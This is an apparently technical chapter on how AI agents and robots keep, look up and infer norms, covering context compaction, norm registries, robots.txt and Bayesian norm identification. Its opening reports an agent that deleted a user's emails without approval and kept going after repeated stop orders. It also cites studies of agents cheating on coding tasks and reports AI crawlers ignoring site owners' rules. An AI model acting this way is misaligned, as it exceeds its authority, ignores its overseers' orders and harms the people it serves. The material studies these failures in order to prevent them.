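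In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and to take no action until told to. Fortune (2026) reported that this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. On the real inbox, the agent started deleting emails without approval, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes an attempt to delete emails. The loss of the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue sent several new orders to stop.

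Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned this case into an experiment with 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. It did so in two of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the user restated the instruction just after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions, so forgetting was not the only cause.

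*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of shortening the text from the effect of losing the rule. Agents crossed a forbidden boundary in 87% of runs when their summaries left out the constraints, and in none of 100 runs when their summaries kept them.

Norms differ in how likely they are to disappear and in how much their loss matters. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models with a deliberately tight limit on summary length. Violations rose from zero to 30% overall. They rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Models often refuse to break the general norms even without being told. Newcomers also find the rules specific to the place they have joined hardest to guess. Rules in the system message, the standing instructions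 that the software preserved during compaction, were not lost.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that more rules go missing with repeated compaction, because each summary draws on the one before. They gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, 0.9 of the rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 by the tenth. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked an average of 2.7 rules, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.5. Both models have since been superseded, and Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries.

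They also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover the goal from its own files, but it can't recover a prohibition that way. The two models with the largest context windows scored about the same on the tasks no matter how early compaction began, so a builder who monitors only task performance could easily miss a lost rule.

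A violation after compaction does not prove that the agent forgot the rule. In the programming tasks, cheating began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that compliance with prohibitions can also fall without compaction. In the worst-affected model, Mistral Large 3, it fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth, while compliance with instructions to do something stayed at 100%. One possible reason is that each visible act of compliance, such as adding a required code to a reply, gives the model an example to copy later, while obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. The prohibition was still in the agent's record, so telling the agent where to find it would not have helped.

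The most direct remedy for compaction is to store norms separately and add them back after each summary. Wang and colleagues used a small language model to extract standing instructions from the user's messages into a list. Ordinary summaries kept an average of 17% of the instructions across their tests, while the list kept more than 90%. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) describes a way to shorten text that treats rules differently from the rest. This method kept all the rules but only about half of the agent's recorded beliefs and preferences, so protecting norms can leave less room for other information.

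A version check can also miss forgotten norms. If a summary says that the robot uses norm version 2 but omits the norms themselves, the robot will keep reporting the right version while lacking the loading-bay ban. The software should instead hash the norms currently in the robot's context each time the robot reports its version. A monitor should also log when each agent compacts its context. If all 20 robots run the same model on similar work, they may compact at about the same time, and six could lose the charging norm within a few steps of one another.

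## Looking norms up and asking for them

Robot 21 has just left the loading bay and lost 50 steps of service, and nothing in its record explains why. If the operator keeps a norm registry, a written record of the norms in force that agents can query, robot 21 doesn't have to work out the missing rule from the penalty. It can recover the rule in six steps:

1. Find the source. Robot 21 needs the registry's address, either from its admission briefing or from a convention that puts every registry in the same place.
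2. Request the norms for its role and context, such as those for carriers near the loading bay.
3. Check that the answer came from the operator, for example by its digital signature, and that its version is current.
4. Translate the norms into actions and places that its own program recognises.
5. Adopt them by adding them to its record and removing any norms they replace.
6. Refresh the copy at regular intervals and whenever its role or location changes.

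The robot should ask for every norm that applies to a carrier, because a robot that has never heard of the loading-bay ban has no reason to ask about it specifically. The second and fourth steps are the hardest to program, because the registry has to select the norms that fit the robot's situation and the robot has to match their wording to actions it can perform.

### Norms attached to contexts

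DynaCROM, a system for JADE (a Java platform for agents), handles the second step. *Contextualizing Normative Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Felicíssimo, Chopinaud and Briot, 2008) has the designer attach each norm to one of four contexts: an environment (such as a country), an organisation, a role, or an interaction between two roles.

The norms go into an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a system and the relations between them. It records which organisation each role belongs to, which environment each organisation is in, and which larger organisation or environment each one is part of. Four rules then pass norms along these links:

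1. An environment also has the norms of the larger environment that contains it.
2. An organisation also has the norms of its parent organisation.
3. An organisation also has the norms of its environment.
4. A role also has the norms of its organisation.

In one example, IMD is a computer-chip supplier in Virginia, and an agent in its supplier role must request a 10% down payment before accepting an order. Virginia has a 6% sales tax, and the first rule adds the US norm that buyers pay in dollars. The third rule passes both norms to IMD, and the fourth passes them to the supplier role. An agent in that role therefore receives three norms, although the designer attached only the down-payment norm to the role.

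A rule engine, a program that derives new facts by applying if-then rules, runs this process in a continuous loop. It reads the ontology and the active rules, derives the norms for the agent's current situation and reports them to the agent. The programmer adds the loop to the agent as a separate behaviour, so the norms stay out of the agent's own code. The operator can change a norm by editing the ontology, or change how norms combine by switching a rule on or off in a text file. Agents receive the updated norms the next time the loop runs.

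Felicíssimo, Choren and colleagues, in *Informing Regulatory Dynamics in Open MASs*, tried this with agents that moved at random between simulated countries and companies. For example, when a customer agent moves from the Canadian branch of a company called Hpie to the Argentine branch, the move updates the agent's location, and the next pass of the loop replaces its norms.

| Source of the norm | Customer of Hpie Canada | Customer of Hpie Argentina |
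|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15% tax on goods collected on the spot or delivered in Canada | Prices already include tax |
| Branch | No limit on which sellers it may buy from | May buy from retailers or distributors |
| Role | None | 10% down payment on every order |
| Parent company, if the second rule is on | May buy only from retailers | May buy only from retailers |

The agent does not need Argentine rules written into its program. If it kept its Canadian norms after the move, it would add a tax that the price already included and omit the down payment.

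In the last row, the Argentine branch lets distributors sell to customers but the parent company does not, and the case study treats the parent's norm as prevailing. In another example, a Chilean branch bars its suppliers from selling directly to customers, the parent permits it, and the parent's norm prevails again. But the four rules only collect norms and don't specify which one prevails, so another programmer's agent could receive the same set and draw the opposite conclusion. Felicíssimo and colleagues leave such conflicts unresolved and suggest giving the norms priorities.

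An agent also has to apply the norms correctly once it has them. In the 2008 paper, a manufacturer can buy a set of parts from IMD for $1,200, less a 10% cash discount and plus 6% tax, for a total of $1,144.80. If IMD adds a further 10% discount to the ontology, the price falls to $1,030.32, and the manufacturer's agent can account for this without a code change. But the paper prices a rival set at $1,090 after taking 15% off $1,450. The correct figure is $1,232.50, so the rival set that the paper recommends during a tax holiday is more expensive than IMD's original offer.

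DynaCROM can also combine norm lookup with enforcement. When an agent installs the lookup behaviour, an add-on called SCAAR inserts checks into the agent's code, either before each regulated action, where they can block it, or afterwards, where they only report a violation. This works if the agent's programmer used the method names that DynaCROM expects and the owner accepts changes to the agent's code. A rival company might refuse, and the operator would have to offer its agents lookup without enforcement or do without them. The DynaCROM papers rely on worked examples and don't measure how much delay or computing load the continuous loop adds.

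### Acting on a norm the agent was not programmed with

An agent can receive the right norm and still not be able to act on it. Many agents follow the belief–desire–intention (BDI) design, in which an agent has beliefs, goals and a library of plans, each triggered by an event such as a new goal or belief. Programmers usually write a plan for complying with each norm in advance, so an unfamiliar norm triggers no plan.

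Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014), in *N-Jason*, get around this by searching the agent's existing plans for one that would satisfy the new norm. In their example, a robot serves beer in a pub. It has a plan for moving to any given position but no plan for fire alarms. At an alarm, a normative system sends it an obligation to be at position (0, 0), the exit, by time 115, with a priority of 100. N-Jason handles the obligation in three stages:

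1. It looks for a plan triggered by the obligation itself and finds none. It then extracts the required outcome, being at (0, 0), and finds that the movement plan has a matching trigger.
2. It checks that the plan's conditions hold, in this case that the robot is not already at the exit.
3. It schedules the plan by priority and deadline. The move takes 5 time units, and the next beer order has a priority of only 10 and a deadline of 130, so the robot goes to the exit first.

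The agent can still break a norm. The scheduler considers the most important tasks first and drops any that can no longer finish on time, including obligations. It lets a prohibited action go ahead only if the action has a higher priority than every prohibition that matches it.

Meneguzzi and Luck (2009) instead change the plan library while the agent runs. Their agents create plans to fulfil obligations they have accepted and suppress plans that would violate prohibitions. A robot that accepted the loading-bay ban would stop using every plan that took it through the bay. Lee and colleagues point out that this method assumes the norms never conflict and does not weigh deadlines or sanctions against the agent's own goals. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents* (2026) adds that such an agent cannot choose to violate a norm. An operator may prefer an agent with this limit, except when breaking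 a norm is the only way to avoid hitting someone.

N-Jason fails when a norm uses words that the agent's plans do not. If the alarm had carried an obligation to "evacuate", the robot would have found no matching plan, even though it could drive to the exit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their agents ignore or violate such norms. N-Jason still stores the obligation among the robot's beliefs, but it has no effect on what the robot does.

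Prohibitions fail less visibly than obligations. Suppose the operator bans "entering dock 4", but the robot's plan for going there is called "collect from bay". The scheduler finds no planned action that matches the ban, so it lets the robot drive in. When the program has no plan that matches an obligation, it can detect this and report it to the operator. But it also finds no match for a prohibition when the robot isn't planning to do the forbidden thing, so it has no reason to report a missing match.

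A match can also be wrong. If the pub measures positions from the exit and the robot measures them from its charging station, the alarm will send the robot to its charger instead of the exit. The operator's admission test can catch such errors.

A shared ontology reduces these problems by giving everyone the same terms. In Felicíssimo, Briot and colleagues' *DynaCROM*, the abstract norm that buyers pay in the seller's national currency becomes "pay in dollars" in the United States and "pay in yen" in Japan, so the agent does not have to work out what "national currency" means. The agent still needs to know how to pay in yen, because neither an ontology nor N-Jason's search gives it an ability it lacks. An agent that cannot comply should tell the operator before the deadline.

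### How web crawlers look up local rules

The web has used a simple norm registry, a file called robots.txt, since 1994. In this file, a site's owner lists the addresses that crawlers may or may not visit. Crawlers are programs that visit web pages automatically, for example to build a search index or collect AI training data, and they are supposed to fetch robots.txt before reading a site. *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out the standard version of the protocol.

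The file always has the same name and location, so a crawler can find it on a site it has never visited. The crawler follows the group of rules under its own name or, if there is none, the group addressed to all crawlers. When several rules match an address, the one with the longest matching path applies, and if an allow rule and a disallow rule tie, the allow rule applies. The protocol therefore settles some of the conflicts that DynaCROM leaves open.

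Robots.txt also combines general and specific norms differently from DynaCROM, where a role's norms add to those of its organisation. In robots.txt, a group of rules for a named crawler replaces the general group. One of the standard's examples bars crawlers in general from a directory called "example", but includes an empty group for a crawler called quxbot, which may therefore visit everything. To place one extra restriction on a particular crawler, a site owner has to repeat all the general rules in that crawler's group, or the crawler will be free to ignore them.

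The standard also covers what a crawler should do when it has an old copy or no copy at all.

| Situation | What the crawler should do |
|---|---|
| It has a saved copy | Use it for no more than 24 hours, unless the file has become unreachable |
| The server replies that the file is unavailable (codes 400–499) | It may visit anything |
| A server or network error makes the file unreachable (codes 500–599) | Treat the whole site as off limits |
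| The error lasts a long time, for example 30 days | It may treat the file as absent or keep using its saved copy |

Under the 24-hour limit, a compliant crawler may keep following a rule for up to a day after the owner changes it. That delay may be acceptable for a search index, but it would be far too long for a traffic rule in a warehouse.

The distinction between an absent file and an unreachable one is useful in any registry, because an agent can conclude from an absent file that there are no rules, but can conclude nothing from a failed connection. The details can still open a site to crawlers by accident. A server that refuses to show a crawler the rules thereby gives it permission to visit everything, because the code for a refused request, 403, falls in the 400–499 range. A site whose server fails for a month can also go from fully closed to fully open without the owner deciding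 anything.

Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells web-scraping tools, found that 24.2% of the top sites it checked had no robots.txt. Another 34.1% had a file with no position on AI crawlers. About 40% blocked AI crawlers, most of them by banning all crawlers. Only 12.7% of sites named an AI crawler in a ban.

The file can also contain norms that a crawler doesn't recognise. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes a newer line called Content-Signal, introduced by the network company Cloudflare. It states separately whether the owner agrees to a page being used for search, as input to an AI system, or for AI training. The standard allows crawlers to interpret additional lines like this but doesn't require them to. An older crawler can therefore obey every rule it recognises and still collect training data against the owner's stated wishes.

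### Whether AI crawlers obey

Compliance with the rules is voluntary. Koster and colleagues state that they "are not a form of access authorization" and advise owners who need protection to use a security measure such as a password.

TollBit, which charges AI crawlers for access to publishers' sites, counts visits that violate robots.txt. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bots' requests did so in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier figure. The trade publication Digiday reported a TollBit figure of 30% for the fourth quarter. The marketing news site PPC Land reported 15% for AI page fetchers in Europe in the first half of 2026. This last figure covers a different region and may count different programs, so it does not show that compliance improved. TollBit also benefits commercially if publishers worry about crawlers.

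These counts don't show how many of the crawlers had read the file. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* mentions an experiment that measured reading and compliance separately. Researchers changed robots.txt on their own servers and recorded how often bots that identified themselves fetched the file and how often they obeyed it. Compliance varied with the type of bot. A clearer rule won't change the behavior of a crawler that never fetches the file, while a crawler that fetches it and visits a disallowed page anyway doesn't need more information.

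Some visits are disputed because people disagree about which programs the rules cover. When a user asks ChatGPT a question, a program called ChatGPT-User may open a web page to answer it. According to PPC Land, OpenAI holds that robots.txt may not apply because a person started the visit, and in December 2025 the company removed a statement that this program complied. Perplexity takes the same position on its equivalent program. In March 2026, Google listed one of its own agents among the programs that generally ignore robots.txt for this reason. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file. A site owner who bans all crawlers may therefore believe the ban covers a program whose maker disagrees. An operator can avoid this dispute by stating in each norm whether it applies to a robot carrying out a person's direct order.

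### Registry, adviser or peers

A robot can also ask another agent, either a designated adviser or a peer. The operator appoints the adviser to answer questions about the norms, and the peers are the other robots.

| | Registry | Designated adviser | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Current once the operator edits it, but saved copies age | As current as the adviser's own copy | Uneven, and worst just after a change |
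| Load | Many small requests to one service | Fewer questions, but each takes longer to answer | Spread across the fleet, but interrupts robots at work |
| If it fails | Nobody can look anything up without a backup | Nobody can get an interpretation | Other robots can still answer |
| False answers | An editing error or break-in misleads everyone | A wrong interpretation misleads everyone who asks | Some robots are out of date, mistaken or lying |

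An adviser is most useful when the text of a norm does not settle a case. A registry can supply the loading-bay ban, but robot 4 may need to know whether the ban applies when its load has fallen off and rolled into the bay. The adviser should log its answers so that it can give the same reply to every robot that asks the same question, and because the operator may want to add the answer to the norm.

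A saved copy stays more current if the robot refreshes it more often. If each of the 20 robots contacts the registry every 20 steps, the registry receives an average of one request per step, and halving the interval doubles the load. To keep the replies short, a robot can send its version number and receive the full text only if there is a newer version.

Suppose messages take up to 10 steps each way. A request may reach the registry just before the operator publishes a change. The robot sends its next request up to 20 steps later and may wait another 20 for the reply, so it can take 40 steps to learn of the change. Allowing 2 more steps for differences between clocks, the operator should publish the change at least 42 steps before it takes effect, or earlier if requests may get lost. The three spaced announcements in the earlier broadcast example needed only 22 steps, but a robot that misses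 all three stays out of date unless it also refreshes regularly, which gives it another chance every 20 steps. A builder can combine the two, using announcements for speed and regular refreshes to update robots that missed them.

Backup copies keep the registry available when one server fails, but they can hold different versions for a while after an edit. A robot that gets version 1 from one copy after seeing version 2 on another should keep version 2. If no copy responds, how long the robot can keep using its saved norms depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

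### What several peers can confirm

Suppose robot 21 cannot reach the registry and asks other robots which side of the aisle to keep to. Each has a 20% chance of giving the wrong side. If their errors are independent and robot 21 follows the majority, it will be wrong about 10% of the time with three peers and 2% of the time with nine. For three peers, the calculation adds the chance that exactly two are wrong to the chance that all three are:

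3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Now suppose the peers all copied the rule from one file, and there is a 10% chance that the file is out of date. If it is, they all give the wrong answer. If it is current, each peer has a one in nine chance of having copied the rule incorrectly. A single peer is still wrong 20% of the time, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2, but asking more peers now helps much less.

| Peers asked | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared file |
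|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 6% | 11% |
| 9 | 2% | 10% |

Asking more peers cannot bring robot 21's error rate below 10%, the chance that the shared file is out of date. Unanimous answers are especially misleading, because robot 21 cannot tell from the number of answers whether the peers are independent or share a file. If five independent peers agree, the chance that they are wrong is only 0.1%. If five peers that share a file agree, the chance is 17%, hardly better than asking one.

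Asking more peers makes the answer less reliable when most peers are wrong. Just after the switch to keep left, 60% of the robots might still have the old rule. Robot 21 would then get the wrong rule 60% of the time if it asked one peer, and about 73% of the time if it followed the majority of nine. It should therefore ask each peer for its norm version and give more weight to a newer one, if the peer can prove the version is genuine.

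Robot 21 should also ask each peer where and when it got the rule. Five robots from one manufacturer may have used the same installation file, and robots that update one another by gossip may all be repeating a single robot's error. One robot from each of three manufacturers could be a better check than ten from the same one, unless all three manufacturers copied the same document. Peers with the same owner may also share a motive to mislead. If robot 12's owner wants other robots in the loading bay, and three of that owner's robots say the bay is open, robot 21 should count them as one answer.

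If a norm is written down, robot 21 can avoid voting by asking a peer for a copy with the operator's digital signature. Robot 12 could still pass on an old signed copy from before the bay was closed, so the signed text should include a version number and an expiry date. An unwritten convention, such as slowing down at a corner where a door sometimes opens, has no text to sign, so robot 21 has to rely on what the others tell it or what it sees them do.

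## Inferring norms from what other agents do

Robot 21 can learn an unwritten convention, such as slowing at the corner where a door sometimes opens, by watching the other robots and working out the rule. This is called norm identification.

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented at a 2013 workshop) argues that agents need this ability when a system drops any of four assumptions. Three of them are among the four that fail in the warehouse, and the other is about briefing newcomers rather than broadcasting changes.

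*Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026) reviews 35 studies published between 2009 and 2024. An agent can identify norms by observation, by trial and error, or by communicating with others. Most of the agent-based studies use observation. Trial and error may involve breaking norms to discover them, and communication needs a protocol that agents from different makers can all use. The review also covers methods that extract norms from contracts, laws and other data. Six of the studies report no experiment and another 13 used only toy examples, so there is little evidence about how most of these methods would work in a real warehouse.

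### Comparing the plan an agent chose with the plans it avoided

Oren and Meneguzzi's method looks for things that agents always do, or never do, on the way to their goals. It needs a record of the agents' actions and a plan library, which breaks each task into smaller tasks and lists the different ways of doing them. The observer and the agents it watches must share this library. The method has five steps:

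1. Identify the plan behind the observed actions. The program treats actions like words and tasks like phrases, and parses a sequence of actions much as a grammar program parses a sentence.
2. List everything the agent did during each task as a possible obligation, and mark it as not prohibited.
3. Generate every other plan that starts from the same place and reaches the same goal.
4. List everything in those plans that the agent did not do as a possible prohibition.
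5. Combine the lists with those from earlier runs. An obligation stays only if agents did the same thing every time the task came up, and a prohibition stays only if nobody has done the prohibited thing.

Suppose robot 21 watches other robots carry loads to the packing station, which they can reach through aisle 2, aisle 3 or the loading bay. The first robot scans its load and uses aisle 2. Scanning the load and using aisle 2 become possible obligations, while using aisle 3 and using the bay become possible prohibitions. A second robot then scans its load and uses aisle 3. Robot 21 concludes that neither aisle is compulsory or forbidden, but scanning may still be required and the bay may still be prohibited.

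Each norm applies during a particular task. In one of Oren and Meneguzzi's examples, a norm forbids travellers to pass through London on the way to somewhere else. It doesn't apply to being in London at other times.

This basic version assumes that agents always follow the norms. If robot 12 takes the shortcut through the bay once, the program permanently deletes the ban from its list. An extended version counts the evidence for and against each norm and keeps the norm if the ratio of supporting to opposing evidence exceeds a threshold. If robots avoided the bay on 97 trips and crossed it on three, the ratio would be about 32 to 1, so a program with a threshold of 10 would keep the ban.

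The published version of this extension has two flaws. It never increases the count against an obligation, so a duty to scan loads stays on the list if one robot scans its load once, however many others skip it. It also lists a place as possibly prohibited if no agent has been seen there, even if no plan led there.

Oren and Meneguzzi tested an earlier version on a simulated road network but did not publish the details. They report that when every driver complied, it found the prohibited and compulsory places and actions. After only a few trips, it also listed many obligations that did not exist. It could wrongly list a place as forbidden if bans elsewhere blocked every route to it, but this did no harm because compliant drivers could not reach it anyway.

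### Weighing a ban against no ban

A single crossing should count against a ban without ruling it out. Bayesian methods achieve this by asking how likely each observation would be if the norm existed and if it did not. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm)

These figures are illustrative. Without a ban, a robot crosses the loading bay on 30% of trips because it is the shortest route. With a ban, robots ignore it on 10% of trips and choose routes on those trips as if it did not exist, so they cross on 10% of 30%, or 3%, of trips. Robot 21 starts with odds of 1 to 20 that there is a ban.

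A trip without a crossing has a probability of 97% with a ban and 70% without one, so it multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.97 / 0.70, or about 1.39. Ten such trips in a row multiply the odds by about 26. A crossing divides them by ten (0.03 / 0.30).

| What robot 21 has seen | Odds of a ban | Probability of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 to 20 | 5% |
| 10 trips without a crossing | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
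| Then 1 trip with a crossing | 0.13 to 1 | 12% |
| Then 7 more trips without a crossing | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |

One crossing therefore offsets the evidence from about seven trips without one. To be 95% sure of the ban, robot 21 would need to see 19 trips in a row without a crossing.

The result depends heavily on how tempting the shortcut is. If robots crossed on only 5% of trips without a ban and 0.5% with one, ten trips without a crossing would multiply the odds of a ban by only 1.6. Robot 21 should therefore watch robots that would gain from crossing.

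Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, apply this calculation to a large set of candidate norms. Their agents move around a map of 35 places. A candidate norm can require or forbid visiting a place at any time, at some point after visiting another place, or immediately after visiting another place. The observer has to know or guess each agent's goal and the routes available to it.

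To calculate the probabilities, the method assumes that an agent first decides whether to comply. If it complies, it chooses at random among the routes that obey the norm. Otherwise it chooses at random among all the routes. For example, if there are three equally attractive routes, one of them through the bay, and agents comply 99% of the time, the probability of a trip through a particular aisle is about 50% with a ban and 33% without one. Observing that trip therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by 1.5, while observing a trip through the bay divides them by 100.

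The method compares each norm with the hypothesis that there are no norms, rather than choosing a single best norm, because several norms can hold at once and different norms can have the same effect. If a junction has only two routes, banning the left one produces the same behaviour as requiring the right one. Robot 21 could never tell these two norms apart, and would not need to unless a third route opened.

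Seven norms were in force in the experiments. The observer adopted the highest-ranked candidates, 18 in most cases, and then made its own plans. Precision was the share of those plans that complied with the real norms. Recall was the share of all truly compliant plans that the inferred norms still allowed. Cranefield and colleagues compared their method with plan recognition and with a data-mining method that learns from sanctions. These were the averages over 50 runs, after 20 observations:

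| Chance that an agent ignored the norms | Bayesian: precision / recall | Data mining: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Plan recognition did badly because it inferred 25 to 27 norms, which together ruled out the lawful plans. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, since the real norms were written in the language the Bayesian method uses. Even the Bayesian observer broke a norm in 33% to 43% of its plans, which would be unacceptable for an agent working next to people unloading trucks.

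The observer in this comparison also saw sanctions, so it could learn even from agents that always ignored the norms. In a separate test with 1% non-compliance, precision after the first observation was about 55% without sanctions and 60% with them. Both precision and recall rose quickly over the first ten observations and slowly after that.

### Assuming that everyone shares the norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* uses richer norms than a map of routes can express. Its agents live among apple fields and a river in a Markov game, a model in which the agents' actions at each step jointly determine the next state and each agent receives its own reward. The agents want to eat apples, so when one leaves some on the tree, a norm may be the reason.

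The learner assumes that there is a single set of norms and that all the other agents know it. This is often false, since some of them may be learning too. But it saves the learner from working out what each agent believes, and lets it combine evidence from the whole population. It then repeats the following steps:

1. For each candidate norm, calculate how valuable each action would be to an agent that followed the norm. Prohibited actions lose value, and an agent with a duty to perform aims to complete it.
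2. Turn the values into probabilities, so that agents are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes make worse choices.
3. Compare these probabilities with what the agents did, and update the probability of the norm.
4. Obey any norm whose probability has reached 95%.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan generated 68 candidate norms by combining features of the environment with different numerical limits. The candidates included sensible rules, such as not taking apples from another agent's land, and odd ones, such as not moving while facing east. Each started with a probability of 5%. Since 68 norms can form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, the program updated each norm's probability separately, as if that norm were the only one.

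In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier systems that learned by trial and error from sanctions had needed millions. This speed depends on the newcomer seeing every state and action and having a reasonably accurate model of the environment and the other agents.

The newcomer also learned many norms that did not exist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan measured precision as the share of its learned norms that were real, and recall as the share of the real norms it learned.

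| Steps watched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 47% | 25% |
| 150 | 43% | 57% |
| 225 | 34% | 79% |
| 300 | 32% | 83% |

By the end, these averages correspond to about 13 learned norms, of which only four were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, precision fell to 6%. More watching helped the newcomer find the real norms but also led it to accept more false ones.

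Some of the false norms were near-copies of real ones. An agent that cleans the river whenever it is more than 30% dirty will also clean it at 40%, so the newcomer could learn a separate duty for each level. Considering the norms together could show that the 40% rule is redundant because the 30% rule already explains the behaviour. Such duplicates do little harm, but a false ban can do more, because the newcomer avoids something useful and its behaviour then becomes evidence of the ban for the next newcomer.

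This can even create norms where none existed. In another experiment, three learners started without norms, tried out ones they thought might exist, watched one another, and eventually agreed on several. Many served no purpose, such as a norm against moving when the river was more than 55% dirty. In a warehouse, newcomers that could watch only one another might similarly agree to avoid an aisle that nobody had closed.

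### Habits and shared goals that look like norms

People also assume that norms are shared. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) reports an experiment in which people inferred norms from the actions of others. They treated norms as constraints on everyone and preferences as belonging to individuals, which let them combine evidence about people in different roles. Before seeing any behaviour, many were already certain that a norm existed, so seeing people comply could hardly make them more confident.

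The assumption helps to separate a personal habit from a norm if the learner watches enough agents. A robot that avoids the bay on ten trips may just prefer the aisles, so seeing ten robots each avoid it once is better evidence of a norm. Alcaraz and colleagues note that methods based on how often a behaviour occurs tend to confuse habits with norms when the observations cover only a few agents.

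A habit that many robots share is harder to rule out. Suppose ten robots come from a manufacturer whose map may leave out the loading bay. Robot 21 considers whether there is a ban, a faulty map, or neither. Relative to neither, it starts with odds of 1 to 20 for the ban and 1 to 10 for the faulty map. If crossings are expected on 3% of trips under either of these two explanations, ten trips without a crossing multiply both sets of odds by 26. The probability of a ban is then only 27%, compared with 57% if a faulty map were not a possibility. Watching more trips by the same robots can never raise it above one third, because every trip supports the faulty map just as much as the ban.

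Shared goals can also look like an obligation. If 20 robots start the day with full batteries and do similar work, they may all go to the charging stations around noon. Plan recognition would list this as a possible obligation. Oren and Meneguzzi note that agents may repeat an action because they have no alternative or because it is the best choice. They also point out that robots can get in one another's way, so traffic in one aisle may push them into another even when no norm is involved.

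More data of the same kind does not solve this. Robot 21 needs cases in which the explanations predict different behaviour:

- A robot that has just received a fresh battery has no need to charge at noon. If it goes to the charging station anyway, a norm becomes more likely.
- A robot from another manufacturer has a different map. If it avoids the bay too, a faulty map becomes less likely.
- When both aisles are blocked, a robot that merely prefers them may cross the bay, while one that obeys a ban should wait.

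An agent can also learn from how others react to a violation, but only if somebody commits one and somebody else responds. Alcaraz and colleagues regard prohibitions as "fundamentally underdetermined from behavior alone" when there are no sanctions or explicit statements. Agents have many reasons not to do something, and in a large environment most possible actions are rare simply because nobody needs them. In the river simulation, the cleaners never let the water get very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move in those conditions and learned a ban on doing so.

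Different groups may also have different norms. If carriers avoid the bay and inspectors cross it, a learner that pools observations of all the robots may infer a weak ban on everyone. Splitting the robots by role would reveal the pattern, but splitting them too finely would make the learner treat each robot's habits as a norm. In the review, fewer studies addressed how to detect such groups than any other question.

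### Duties that seldom come up

A learner can test the loading-bay ban on every trip, but it can test the duty to report a dropped load only when somebody drops one. Suppose this happens once in 200 trips. A robot reports the drop 95% of the time if it has a duty to and 20% of the time otherwise, so each report multiplies the odds that the duty exists by 4.75. If those odds start at 1 to 20, two reported drops make them slightly better than even. Two drops take 400 trips on average, whereas the ban reached better than even odds after only ten trips. Robot 21 has a 61% chance of seeing no drops in its first 100 trips.

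Plan recognition handles this badly. The basic version keeps every imaginable duty connected with a task as a candidate until some agent performs that task. Before the first drop, the candidates would include reporting the load, circling it and driving to the charger. After the first drop, they would include whatever that one robot happened to do. Robot 21 also has to detect the report, which is a radio message rather than a movement. If it can't, it may mistake a robot that reported the drop and drove on for one that drove on without reporting.

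Some duties come up often but are hard to fulfil. In the river simulation, farmers had to pay cleaners in apples, which meant running after the cleaners. After 300 steps, the newcomer's confidence in this duty averaged only 40%, because the newcomer often took the farmers' failures as a sign that there was no such norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a better learner would distinguish an agent that ignores a duty from one that tries and fails. For example, a robot's repeated calls to a supervisor whose line is busy are evidence of a duty to report, even though the robot never gets through.

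Rare duties are therefore hard to learn by observation. An operator can write them down, or stage the situation that triggers them while newcomers watch, for example by having a robot drop an empty box and report it.

### When the true norm is not on the list

Comparing candidate norms shows only which one fits best, and the real norm may not be among them. Suppose the real norm bans robots from the bay only while people are unloading trucks, which is half the time. Robots then cross on 3% of trips during unloading and 30% at other times, or 16.5% overall. If robot 21 considers only a permanent ban and no ban, each crossing divides the odds of a ban by ten, and the trips without a crossing don't raise them enough to compensate. After 100 trips, the odds of a ban would typically have fallen by a factor of tens of thousands. Robot 21 would then be very confident that there is no ban, and would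 drive into the bay while people are unloading.

Robot 21 could detect the problem by checking whether its best explanation fits the data. A crossing rate of 16.5% is halfway between the 3% and 30% that its two explanations predict. The crossings would also cluster at certain times. Either sign should prompt the robot to look for another explanation, and to stay out of the bay until it finds one.

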